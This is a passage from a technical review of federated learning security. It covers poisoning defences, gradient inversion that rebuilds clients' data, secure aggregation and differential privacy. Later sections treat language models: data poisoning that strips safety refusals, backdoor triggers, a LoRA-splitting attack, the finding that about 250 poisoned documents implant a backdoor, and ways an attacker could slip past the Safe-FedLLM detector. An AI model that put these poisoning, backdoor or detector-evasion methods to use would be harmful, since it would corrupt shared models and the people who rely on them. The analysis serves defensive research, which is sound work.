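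FLPoison also has several of the weaknesses that Khan and colleagues describe. It uses MNIST, has no cross-device setting and reports no results for individual clients. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting efficiency and privacy along with accuracy, because a method can improve one while worsening another. FLPoison does measure time. DnC took 735 times as long as a plain average, while Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the median took between 15 and 53 times as long.

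All of these studies are selective. Khan and colleagues picked three defences because they differed from one another, Zhang and colleagues generally favoured frequently cited methods, and *BackFed* includes only methods with public code. Methods without public code may have worse errors, or may come from companies that use them in working systems. The studies show that certain faults are common and can reverse a conclusion, but they can't show what share of all published defences would fail a fair test.

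### Comparison with centralised training

Khan and colleagues begin their 2025 audit by complaining that no guidelines exist for evaluating federated defences. Centralised training had such guidance earlier. They cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), in which Carlini and colleagues list common mistakes in testing defences against manipulated inputs. Its advice on choosing attacks and on adaptive testing overlaps with the audit's. Four of the audit's five authors had published a shorter list of pitfalls for federated learning in 2023.

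The delay looks smaller given the ages of the two fields. By Biggio and Roli's history, research on machine-learning security was 15 years old in 2019, while federated learning was seven years old in 2023. Federated learning researchers had less work to do because they could borrow most of the advice, but the dates are not evidence that the field was unusually slow to examine its own methods.

Researchers also tend to write guidance because results have been unreliable. The failed defences that Avent and colleagues described came from centralised training. Khan and colleagues compare their list of pitfalls with one by Arp and colleagues (2022), who studied machine learning in computer security more generally. Both lists include unsuitable baselines, misleading performance measures and testing only in the laboratory.

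Khan and colleagues didn't count the same faults in a similar set of papers on centralised defences, so the audit's percentages can't show that federated research is worse. If 40% of centralised papers also used only simple attacks, the figure would describe machine-learning security as a whole.

*BackFed* cites several comprehensive benchmarks for backdoors in centralised training but finds few for federated learning. Part of the reason is that a federated benchmark has more settings to fix. In addition to the data, the model, the attack and the amount of poison, which a centralised benchmark must also fix, it must set the number of clients, how their data differ, how many take part in each round, how long each one trains and when the attackers appear.

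FLPoison needed 2,040 combinations while covering only two data sets, two algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity. Adding three values each for the number of clients, the number per round and the share of attackers would raise the total to 55,080. Nobody can run every defence in every setting, so a shared benchmark has to leave most settings out. Researchers can't choose well which settings to keep until they agree on which real systems and attackers the tests should represent.

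## Recovering clients' data, and the conflict between hiding and checking updates

In 2019, researchers showed that a server could rebuild a client's pictures from its update. They have since disagreed about which conditions are realistic and how often the attack would work outside a laboratory. If updates reveal data, clients need to hide their updates from the server, but most defences against poisoning require the server to compare them.

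### How an update reveals data

Suppose that one neuron in a network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a number $b$, called the bias, to give $z = w \cdot x + b$. When a client trains on a single example, it works out how the error $L$ changes with each of these parameters:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

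The server can recover the client's input $x$ exactly by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. For example, if $x$ is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and $\partial L/\partial z$ is 0.4, the weight gradient is (0.08, 0.36, 0.20) and the bias gradient is 0.4. The division also works if the client takes one training step and sends the change in its parameters, because the step size multiplies both gradients and cancels.

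With two examples, the division returns a mixture of their inputs. If the second input is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and its $\partial L/\partial z$ is 0.1, the combined gradients give (0.28, 0.74, 0.46), which is four parts of the first input to one part of the second. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review with its own experiments, explains that exact recovery requires a neuron in the network's first layer that only one example activates. In a later layer, the division returns the earlier layers' output instead of the original input.

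### Searching for data that fits the update

Most attacks on ordinary networks search for the data instead. The attacker starts with a picture of random noise, calculates the gradient that this picture would have produced, and compares it with the gradient the client sent. It then alters the picture slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this thousands of times. Researchers call this gradient inversion. The attacker is looking for

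$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(g(x),\, g^{*}\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient that a guess $x$ would produce, $g^{*}$ is the client's gradient and $D$ measures how far apart they are. $R$ penalises guesses that don't look like real data, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and demonstrated it on small, shallow networks, with no penalty $R$. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared the gradients' directions instead of their sizes and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which let them recover larger pictures from deeper networks. Both attacks worked less well when a batch contained more than eight pictures, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, and a later attack, GradInversion, raised the number to 48.

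*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) pointed out that Geiping and colleagues implicitly made two strong assumptions. Their attacker knew both the labels of the pictures and the averages and variances that the client's network used to rescale each batch. A server doesn't normally receive the labels, although it can sometimes work them out from the gradient. Later researchers have often kept the assumption about labels. For example, Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain them, so their experiments may overstate the danger.

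### Conditions that still allow recovery

Guo and colleagues tested how the basic attack depends on training conditions, using 64 pictures from each of several public data sets. ResNet is a common family of image networks, and the number in each model's name is its number of layers.

| Condition | Easier to recover | Harder to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in a batch | One or a few | Dozens |
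| Size of picture | 32 by 32 pixels | 224 by 224 pixels |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 |
| Stage of training | Untrained | Well trained |
| Labels in a batch | All different | Several the same |
| Local training | One step | Several passes through the data |

The choice of network can matter more than the size of the batch. A single picture was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 was from ResNet-18. Labels also had a large effect. In batches of four small pictures, the recovered images scored 0.74 for similarity to the originals (1 means identical) when all the labels differed and 0.41 when all were the same. An untrained network leaks more, so an attacker would do best in the first rounds, unless the server starts from a pretrained model.

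Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem that sets an upper limit on the attacker's error. The limit grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values in each picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so its limit is seven times as high. The theorem only limits how badly the attack can do, so it doesn't prove that larger pictures are safer. It also assumes that the attacker's search problem has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is unlikely for a deep network.

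They advise clients to use larger batches and to train for several steps before reporting. Their results only loosely support training for several steps, and don't support using larger batches in this setting. When the server knew how the clients trained and each client made one pass through its data, the similarity score rose from 0.30 with one picture per batch to 0.51 with 16. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass, which probably makes the client's training easier to imitate. Five passes with batches of 16 gave 0.53, so extra training didn't protect clients there either. The recovered pictures were poor in every case, but a blurred face or scan may still identify somebody.

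Attacks that use a generator, a second model that produces realistic pictures, can give misleading results. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and found that one such attack still produced a convincing picture of the right kind of object. The attack had relied on the label and on what the generator had learned elsewhere, and had used almost no information from the client. Another such attack worked only on networks with the sigmoid function, a component that few designers now use.

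In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) go further than Guo and colleagues. They consider it improbable that a server that follows the rules could recover pictures from modern image models, even from a batch of one. Earlier reviews by Du and colleagues and by Carletti and colleagues had concluded that realistic conditions limit these attacks much more than the early demonstrations implied. Valadi and colleagues strengthened the attack before testing it, which makes their negative result more credible. They also tested three models that locate objects in pictures. All three resisted the attack when clients trained in the usual way, but one, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients froze the averages and variances used for rescaling.

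Testing YOLOv8-nano also showed that a researcher could easily mistake a failed attack for evidence that a model is safe. As the attacker's guess approached the true picture, the quantity that the attacker minimises changed by only about one part in ten billion. Calculations at ordinary precision could not detect so small a change, and the attack failed for that reason alone. Earlier reports that a model resisted inversion may be wrong for the same reason.

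Valadi and colleagues' conclusion also does not cover attackers who have learned what the clients' data usually looks like. They acknowledge that GradViT, an attack that uses such knowledge, recovered 224-by-224-pixel pictures from vision transformers, a newer type of image model. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, so independent replication would be useful.

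Their results don't cover text or tables of records either. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks have since spread to text, large batches and leakage over several rounds. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that attackers might be able to recover patients' information from the shared weights, and the project was not extended. The regulator's concern was reasonable because models for tables often begin with the kind of layer whose inputs attackers can recover by simple division. Studies of image models can't determine how serious that risk is for tables.

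### Servers that alter the model

A server that violates the protocol can recover clients' data much more effectively. In Robbing the Fed, an attack by Fowl and colleagues, the server adds a layer at the start of the model that sorts pictures by a simple property such as brightness. Each neuron responds only to pictures brighter than its cutoff. Suppose a batch contains pictures with brightness 0.31, 0.44 and 0.72. A neuron with a cutoff of 0.4 responds to the second and third, and one with a cutoff of 0.5 responds only to the third. The server subtracts the second neuron's gradients from the first's, which leaves the second picture's contribution, and then divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient as before to recover the picture.

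Guo and colleagues ran this attack with 1,000 neurons and recovered between 60 and 61 of 64 pictures exactly, even when all 64 were in a single batch. This is about what chance would give, since about 60 of 64 pictures will have an interval to themselves if the cutoffs make every interval equally likely. The size of the pictures and the stage of training made little difference. But each neuron needs a weight for every value in the picture, so for large colour pictures the added layer has about 150 million weights, compared with about 12 million parameters in all of ResNet-18.

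Other attacks change only the parameters. In Fishing, by Wen and colleagues, the server makes the model less confident about one class, so examples of that class dominate the gradient. The server can then isolate one example's gradient from a large batch, but it usually still has to search for the picture that produced it.

Guo and colleagues regard these attacks as impractical because clients can easily detect a changed model. Hospitals with their own engineers could inspect each model before training it, but a phone's owner can't. The phone's software would have to do so, and the company that runs the server often writes that software too. Whether clients can detect tampering therefore depends on who controls their software, which Guo and colleagues didn't study.

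### How secure aggregation works

Clients can avoid much of this risk if the server never sees any client's individual update. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 5, 2 and −1, which add up to 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 40 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 72 for B and C. The first client in each pair adds the number to its update, and the second subtracts it from its own.

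| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +13 | 58 |
| B | 2 | −40 +72 | 34 |
| C | −1 | −13 −72 | −86 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server learns only the total. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so the size of a masked value reveals nothing. Each pair of clients agrees on one short secret, called a seed, and both expand it into the same long list of random numbers, so they don't have to exchange a number for every parameter.

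Phones that drop out complicate this. If C disappears after A and B have sent their numbers, the server gets 92, although their true total is 7, because the masks no longer cancel and add 85. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each client gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance, and the missing masks can be rebuilt from enough of those pieces. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) praises the method for leaving the model's accuracy unchanged but objects to the extra communication, which some devices and networks can't handle. If every pair of clients needs a seed, 1,000 clients need 499,500 seeds.

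The total can still reveal data. To the attacker it looks like the gradient of one large batch, so the protection depends on how many clients take part. *Learning to Invert* (2022) says that inversion remains effective under secure aggregation, while *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* reported a year earlier that attacks had worked only on batches of up to 100. These statements can both be true, because three hospitals that each use eight scans produce a combined batch of 24, well within that range, while 1,000 phones with 50 examples each produce one of 50,000. Collusion is another weakness, since if B and C tell the server their updates, it can subtract them from the total of 6 to obtain A's.

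A malicious server can also defeat the protocol. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends different parameters to different clients, so that the sum of the updates reveals one client's update. LOKI, by Zhao and colleagues, gives each client a slightly different first layer, which keeps their contributions separate within the sum. Both attacks depend on clients receiving different models, so clients could prevent them by comparing a short fingerprint of the model before training, provided the server can't tamper with their communication.

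### Checking updates that nobody can see

Suppose C is malicious and sends −1,086 instead of −86. The total becomes −994, and the server can't identify which client was responsible. It can't take a median or run Krum, because both need the separate updates. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues concluded that clients' data must be protected without combining updates if the server is to check them. In *Federated Learning Security*, which describes a project at Queen's University Belfast, Martinez del Rincon and Alouani also warn that secure aggregation can make poisoning harder to detect. They plan a benchmark that includes attacks designed to resemble honest updates.

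Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' conclusion is too strong, because the obstacle is mostly the amount of computation required. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that a group can compute any function of hidden inputs, including a median. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) explain that adding hidden inputs takes little computation, while finding medians and nearest neighbours takes much more. To run Krum on 100 updates with a million parameters each, the clients or servers would have to calculate 4,950 distances between hidden updates in every round, which requires about five billion multiplications.

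Krum outputs one client's update, so even a perfectly secret computation would give the server exactly what the clients wanted to hide. Cryptography cannot solve this problem, but Multi-Krum reduces it by averaging several updates.

Researchers have proposed several cheaper compromises:

- *Proofs about hidden updates*. In RoFL, which Lycklama and colleagues first described in 2021, each client sends a locked version of its update along with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the server that the update is within a permitted size without revealing anything else about it. In EIFFeL, by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, clients receive pieces of one another's updates and check them together, which works if few enough of the clients are malicious. EIFFeL allows other tests too, such as comparing an update with a public reference.
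- *Trusted hardware*. The server combines updates inside an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read. Clients send encrypted updates after checking which program the enclave runs. The program can use any aggregation rule.
- *Groups*. The server divides the clients into groups at random, uses secure aggregation within each group, and applies a median or another robust rule to the group totals.
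- *Anonymous updates*. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest that clients pass their updates to one another before someone submits them. The server sees every update but doesn't know whose it is.

Proofs that each update is small make norm bounding possible under secure aggregation, but they don't show that clients trained honestly. Updates within the bound can still add up to serious damage over many rounds, as they do in PoisonedFL. The proofs also take more resources for larger models, because they have to cover every parameter.

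An enclave avoids most of the cryptographic computation, but clients have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a way to observe the enclave from outside. Memory can also be a limit. A rule that compares 5,000 updates of a million parameters each needs about 20 gigabytes to hold them, at the usual four bytes per parameter. Some companies already use enclaves for federated learning.

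When the server checks group totals instead of individual updates, larger groups improve privacy but weaken robustness, because each attacker can spoil more honest updates. Suppose that five of 100 clients are attackers and the server forms ten groups of ten. About a third of the time, the attackers land in five different groups and corrupt half the totals, which is more than any robust rule can tolerate. Groups of two would leave at least 45 of the 50 totals honest, but a client that learned its group's total could work out its partner's update.

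Anonymity still lets the server compare updates, but it rules out defences such as FLDetector, which follow each client from round to round. It also doesn't stop inversion. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues recommend anonymity only when the data contains nothing that identifies a person, such as a name or a photograph. They also point out that with existing networks for anonymous messages, clients would have to trust whoever runs the network instead of the server.

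### What differential privacy adds

These methods control who sees the updates, but they don't limit what the total or the finished model reveals. Differential privacy limits this through clipping and random noise. If clients add the noise themselves, it also protects their individual updates, so the server can inspect each one without learning much about any record.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite experiments by Wei and colleagues in which the model's accuracy fell significantly even when $\varepsilon$ was between 30 and 100. They argue that only values below 1 give robust protection and that such values are incompatible with reasonable accuracy. Part of their argument relies on a simple rule that adds up the privacy losses from separate rounds, so each of 100 rounds may use only a hundredth of the total. With more careful accounting, which was already available, the necessary noise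 grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 rounds need about ten times the noise of one round instead of 100 times.

Noise also interferes with robust aggregation. It spreads the honest updates apart, which makes a false update harder to distinguish from them. The effect grows with the number of parameters, which makes the condition for Krum's guarantee even harder to meet. In 2021 Guerraoui and colleagues conjectured that combining noise with robust aggregation was impractical, because clients would need larger batches as models grew.

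### A proved limit on combining privacy and robustness

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy any method must lose. Let $K$ clients hold $n$ examples each, with up to $f$ of the clients hostile, and let $\zeta^2$ measure how much honest clients' gradients differ. If a method protects each example with differential privacy against a curious server, then in the worst case the trained model's error exceeds the minimum by at least about

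$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 K n^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{K}\,\zeta^2$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, and "about" leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of privacy alone, and the third is the cost of robustness alone, which Karimireddy and colleagues had already established. The second is an extra cost of having both.

The extra error arises because the server doesn't know which clients are honest, so its answer has to suit every possible group of $K-f$ clients. In the proof, $f$ clients hold only −1, all but one of the others hold only +1, and the remaining client's data is unknown. An answer with error at most $\varrho$ for every group also gives an estimate of this client's average, with error of at most about $\varrho\,(K-f)/(f+1)$. But under differential privacy, any estimate of one client's average from $n$ examples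 must have error of at least about $1/(\varepsilon^2 n^2)$. So $\varrho$ must be at least about $(f+1)/(K-f)$ times that amount, which gives the second term.

This extra error can be very small. Dividing the second term by the first gives $f/d$, so with $f = 10$ attackers and $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ parameters, having both protections adds one part in 100,000 to the error from privacy alone. This requires an exceptionally good aggregation rule. The known guarantees for the median contain an additional factor of $d$, which would make the extra error ten times the error from privacy alone.

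Allouah and colleagues found a rule that reaches the limit for strongly convex problems, up to a logarithmic factor, but it is impractically slow. It examines every way of leaving out $f$ clients and keeps the group whose updates vary least in the direction where they vary most. With ten attackers among 100 clients, it would have to examine about 17 trillion groups. They tested it only on a small scale.

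The proof of the limit's first term requires a very small $\varepsilon$, below 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, though a slightly weaker version avoids this condition. The proof of the second term requires only that $\varepsilon$ be below 1. More importantly, the limit assumes that the server is curious and that clients can't communicate with one another. When clients trust the server and only the finished model needs protection, other researchers have shown that privacy and robustness can help each other. The paper also cites a result by Li and colleagues that the two costs separate if attackers can corrupt only their data and the noise is then added honestly. The proved conflict therefore mainly affects clients who distrust the server and face attackers able to rewrite updates.

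### Noise that cancels

The 2025 paper by Allouah and colleagues avoids the limit by letting clients share secrets with each other. In their algorithm, CafCor, each pair of clients agrees on a seed, as in secure aggregation, and one adds the random noise that the other subtracts. The noise is strong enough to protect each update but weak enough for the server to compare the updates. Most of this noise cancels in the average. Each client usually also adds a little independent noise, which doesn't cancel and so protects the average.

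If the server rejects a client's update, the noise that client shared with the others no longer cancels, so the error grows with the number of attackers. The table gives the part of the error due to privacy when the method protects all of a client's data, again omitting constants and logarithms.

| Arrangement | Error due to privacy | Relative size for 100 clients, 5 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server adds the noise, no attackers | $d/(K^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
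| CafCor | $(f+1)\,d/(K^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 6 |
| Each client adds independent noise | $d/(K\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

CafCor's aggregation rule is much faster than the one from 2023. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of the updates that lie furthest out in that direction, and repeats this at most $2f$ times. If CafCor used the trimmed mean instead, its guarantee would be about 100 times worse for 100 clients, and worse than the guarantee for independent noise.

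In simulations with 100 clients, five of them hostile, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on FashionMNIST. This matched the accuracy of training with a trusted server and no attackers, while independent noise left accuracy at around 30% or less. When the attackers also gave the server their seeds, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%. But the privacy settings were very weak. With $\varepsilon$ at 27.8 for MNIST and 39.6 for FashionMNIST, the privacy guarantee allows one client's data to make an outcome more than a trillion times more likely. The noise might still prevent an inversion attack, but the simulations didn't test this. The honest clients also had similar data in this comparison, and the simulations used existing attacks not adapted to CafCor.

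CafCor suits hospitals that train together for months, because each pair has to agree on seeds only once. Phones that take part in a single round would have to agree on new seeds every time. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether CafCor's accuracy is the best possible for clients who share secrets, so exactly how much accuracy must be lost to both hide and check updates in that setting is still an open mathematical question.

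Most of these guarantees, including CafCor's, also assume that gradients can't exceed a fixed length. Even the simple error $x^2$ breaks this assumption, because its gradient, $2x$, grows without limit. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* that a method can protect against attackers and a curious server without assuming this limit. They also note that the published error rate of an earlier method, DP-BREM, is lower than the proved minimum, and attribute this to an unrealistic assumption about the clients' running averages. Their experiments used only MNIST.

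## Early experiments on federated training of language models

Researchers developed most of the attacks and defences covered so far on small image classifiers, and since about 2024 have also tried them on language models with billions of parameters. Organisations that hold private text, such as hospitals with clinical notes, might want to adapt a language model together without pooling that text. They would usually take a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, or train it a little further for their own purpose.

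### Small adapters instead of whole models

A full update for the 7B version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, contains more than 6.7 billion numbers. Clients therefore usually leave the model unchanged and train a small addition called an adapter. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

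If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $A$ has 32 columns and $B$ has 32 rows, so together they contain only 262,144. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used adapters with 16.8 million parameters for the whole of Llama 2, about 0.25% of the model. That many parameters is still enough to weaken distance-based rules such as Krum.

The server often averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client sends $A=1$ and $B=3$ while another sends $A=3$ and $B=1$. Each client's update would add $AB=3$ to the weight, but $A$ and $B$ both average to 2, so the server adds 4. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that exploits this separation. The malicious client chooses an $A$ and a $B$ that each look normal but are harmful in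 combination. They report that the attack worsened several language models' answers without triggering standard checks.

They call this weakness irreducible in systems that handle the matrices separately, but a server could also check the products. It can compare two clients' products without computing either in full, because

$$\langle A_iB_i,\,A_jB_j\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\!\big[(A_i^{\top}A_j)(B_jB_i^{\top})\big]$$

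and each bracket is only a 32-by-32 matrix in the example above. Dong and colleagues accept that such checks are mathematically feasible and say that designers avoid them to keep their systems simple and scalable.

Adapters don't necessarily protect clients' text either. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes an attack that adds a layer to the model to record training examples in its gradients. In theory, the attack could recover thousands of examples without affecting the model's performance. It still works when clients train the rest of the model through adapters, but the added layer needs full training. Clients might therefore be able to block the attack by training only adapters.

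### Harmful answers as training data

Developers train many language models to follow requests through instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good answers. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when malicious clients train on harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

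Ye and colleagues simulated ten clients, three of them malicious, with 500 examples each. The server chose three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. Honest clients used real conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Malicious clients used either BeaverTails, a public data set with safety labels, or MaliciousGen, which Ye and colleagues generated with another language model.

The table shows how often the final model responded safely to harmful requests in two of the four combinations tested. "Phrases" is a score from matching set phrases in the answer, and "judge" is a score from a language model trained to assess safety.

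| Training | LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails: phrases | Judge | WildChat and MaliciousGen: phrases | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 43.3% |
| Attack, plain average | 49.8% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Median | 48.7% | 23.9% | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Krum | 55.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% | 7.9% |
| DnC | 56.0% | 25.4% | 45.6% | 9.0% |
| Repair after training | 77.3% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 72.5% |

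According to the paper's abstract, existing defences improved safety by at most 4%, but DnC raised the phrase score by 15 points in the second combination. Still, none of the six defences tested, which also included FoolsGold and Residual, came close to restoring the original scores.

Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to the similarity between harmful and ordinary training. Both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so they produce similar updates. The small rounds must also have contributed. With three attackers among ten clients, at least two of the three chosen clients are malicious in about 18% of rounds, and no aggregation rule can withstand a malicious majority. Rounds of three are also too small for Krum's guarantee to apply. But Krum and DnC also did poorly in simulations with 50 and 100 clients, so small rounds may not fully explain the failure.

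The experiment also started from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It therefore shows that attackers can stop a model from learning to refuse, which may be easier than removing existing safeguards.

The server can apply the proposed repair without identifying the attackers. After the last round, it fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some with refusals of harmful requests and some with helpful answers to ordinary ones. In the version shown in the table, another language model writes these examples. Helpfulness hardly changed in the first combination and fell slightly in the second. This approach suits language models because the server can write its own harmful requests and test the model without seeing any client's data. It is less promising against a backdoor, since the server doesn't know which trigger to test.

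### Whether malicious updates look different

Two papers from 2026 dispute the claim that servers can't recognise malicious updates to language models. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails datasets, two malicious clients out of ten reduced Llama's judge score from 75.8% to 20.8%, and three reduced it to 14.8%. With three malicious clients, the best of seven existing defences raised the score to only 20.6%.

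Tao and colleagues' own defence raised it to between 66% and 77%, depending on the version. Before federated training begins, the server trains a simple classifier on adapter updates labelled honest or malicious. The classifier uses only the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer, and the server gives less weight to clients whose updates it flags. To achieve these results, the server needed examples of malicious updates from the same data sets that the attackers used. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that each classifier may work for only one model and that all clients must start their adapters from the same random numbers.

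An attacker who knew the defence could evade it in obvious ways. Two of the three versions stop updating clients' ratings after round 20, because the classifier becomes less accurate as the model changes. A malicious client could train on harmless data until then and keep its good rating for the remaining 80 rounds. In the third version, each client trains a second adapter that the server uses only for detection. A client that controls its own software could train this adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data.

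Chen, Xu and colleagues found that malicious updates in backdoor attacks resembled one another more than honest ones did. Their defence, FedGraph, links two clients if their updates point in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.8). It then groups clients with similar positions in the resulting network and excludes those outside the main group. In one set of tests on Llama 2, with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, it caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones.

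The paper's measurements of ordinary performance cast doubt on the experiment. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words, would score 32,000. Chen, Xu and colleagues report about 256,000 for plain averaging and 353 for FedGraph. Either training had wrecked the undefended model or the measurement was faulty. The experiment also used existing attacks, whereas attackers who knew the defence could try to make their updates less alike.

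These findings may be consistent with those of Ye and colleagues, who looked for groups of similar updates only at round 100 and used attackers with two different data sets. A trained classifier can also find a difference that a measure of overall similarity misses. Timing may also matter. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) found that the trace a backdoor leaves in updates grows quickly, peaks and then fades. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples cause little further change, so the updates of clients who hold them look normal again.

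### Poison that honest clients hold

Zhao and colleagues studied clients that follow the rules but have unknowingly collected poisoned text, for example from a public data set. In their simulations with ten clients, the trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf". When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93% to nearly 100% of triggered questions. When 2% was poisoned, it still worked on more than 70%.

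In their abstract, they call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but their results are less bleak. Krum and FreqFed, a defence that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the backdoor's success close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. Both defences failed when most clients held poisoned data, as their assumptions would predict. The clients also had similar data, which favours such defences.

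The number of poisoned examples may not be enough to predict whether a federated attack will work, because their distribution across clients also seems to matter. When four of the ten clients each had 10% poisoned data, or 4% of all the data, the backdoor worked a little more than 60% of the time without a defence. Half as much poisoned data, spread evenly over all ten clients, worked at least as well.

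### The finding that about 250 documents are enough

In centralised training, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter much more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on proportionally more text.

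Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

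Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The number 250 isn't a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly operate a software tool. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether it would survive the safety training developers usually add.

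Suppose 1,000 clients in federated learning hold 10,000 documents each. Then 250 poisoned documents are 0.0025% of all the data, but 2.5% of one client's. That client is 0.1% of the clients, exactly the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for data poisoning. With a million such clients, one client could still hold all 250 documents but would be only 0.0001% of the clients. If the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, an attacker could stay far below a percentage ceiling and still succeed.

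There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over unchanged. If every client sent one gradient computed on all its data, their weighted average would equal the gradient on the pooled data, so federated and centralised training would be the same. In federated averaging, each client takes many training steps on its own before the server averages the updates. In a round of 50 equally weighted clients, the poisoned client's update makes up 2% of that average. If the server picks 50 of the 1,000 clients at random, that client is also absent from 95% of rounds, and clean training in between may weaken the backdoor. However, the client trains on the same 250 documents every time the server selects it, and an attacker who controls the client's software could enlarge the update.

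Nobody seems to have published a test of whether poisoning a model takes a near-constant number of examples under federated averaging. Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, and Zhao and colleagues report percentages rather than counts. The attackers in the main experiments by Ye and colleagues held 1,500 harmful examples out of 5,000, so both the count and the percentage were high. A test would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean clients, then compare one poisoned client with many slightly poisoned ones. It could use fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

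### Training on strangers' computers

Some developers train language models over the internet on computers that volunteers or paid strangers provide. These contributors usually supply computing power rather than private data. The organiser can therefore choose the training text and repeat a contributor's calculation to check it. A server can't do either when the training data are records that a hospital keeps private.

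In 2025, the American company Prime Intellect had outside contributors generate answers with the current version of INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, and used those answers to train it further. The company says a method called TOPLOC checks that each answer came from the correct model. Contributors don't send model updates, so they have less control over training than federated clients do.

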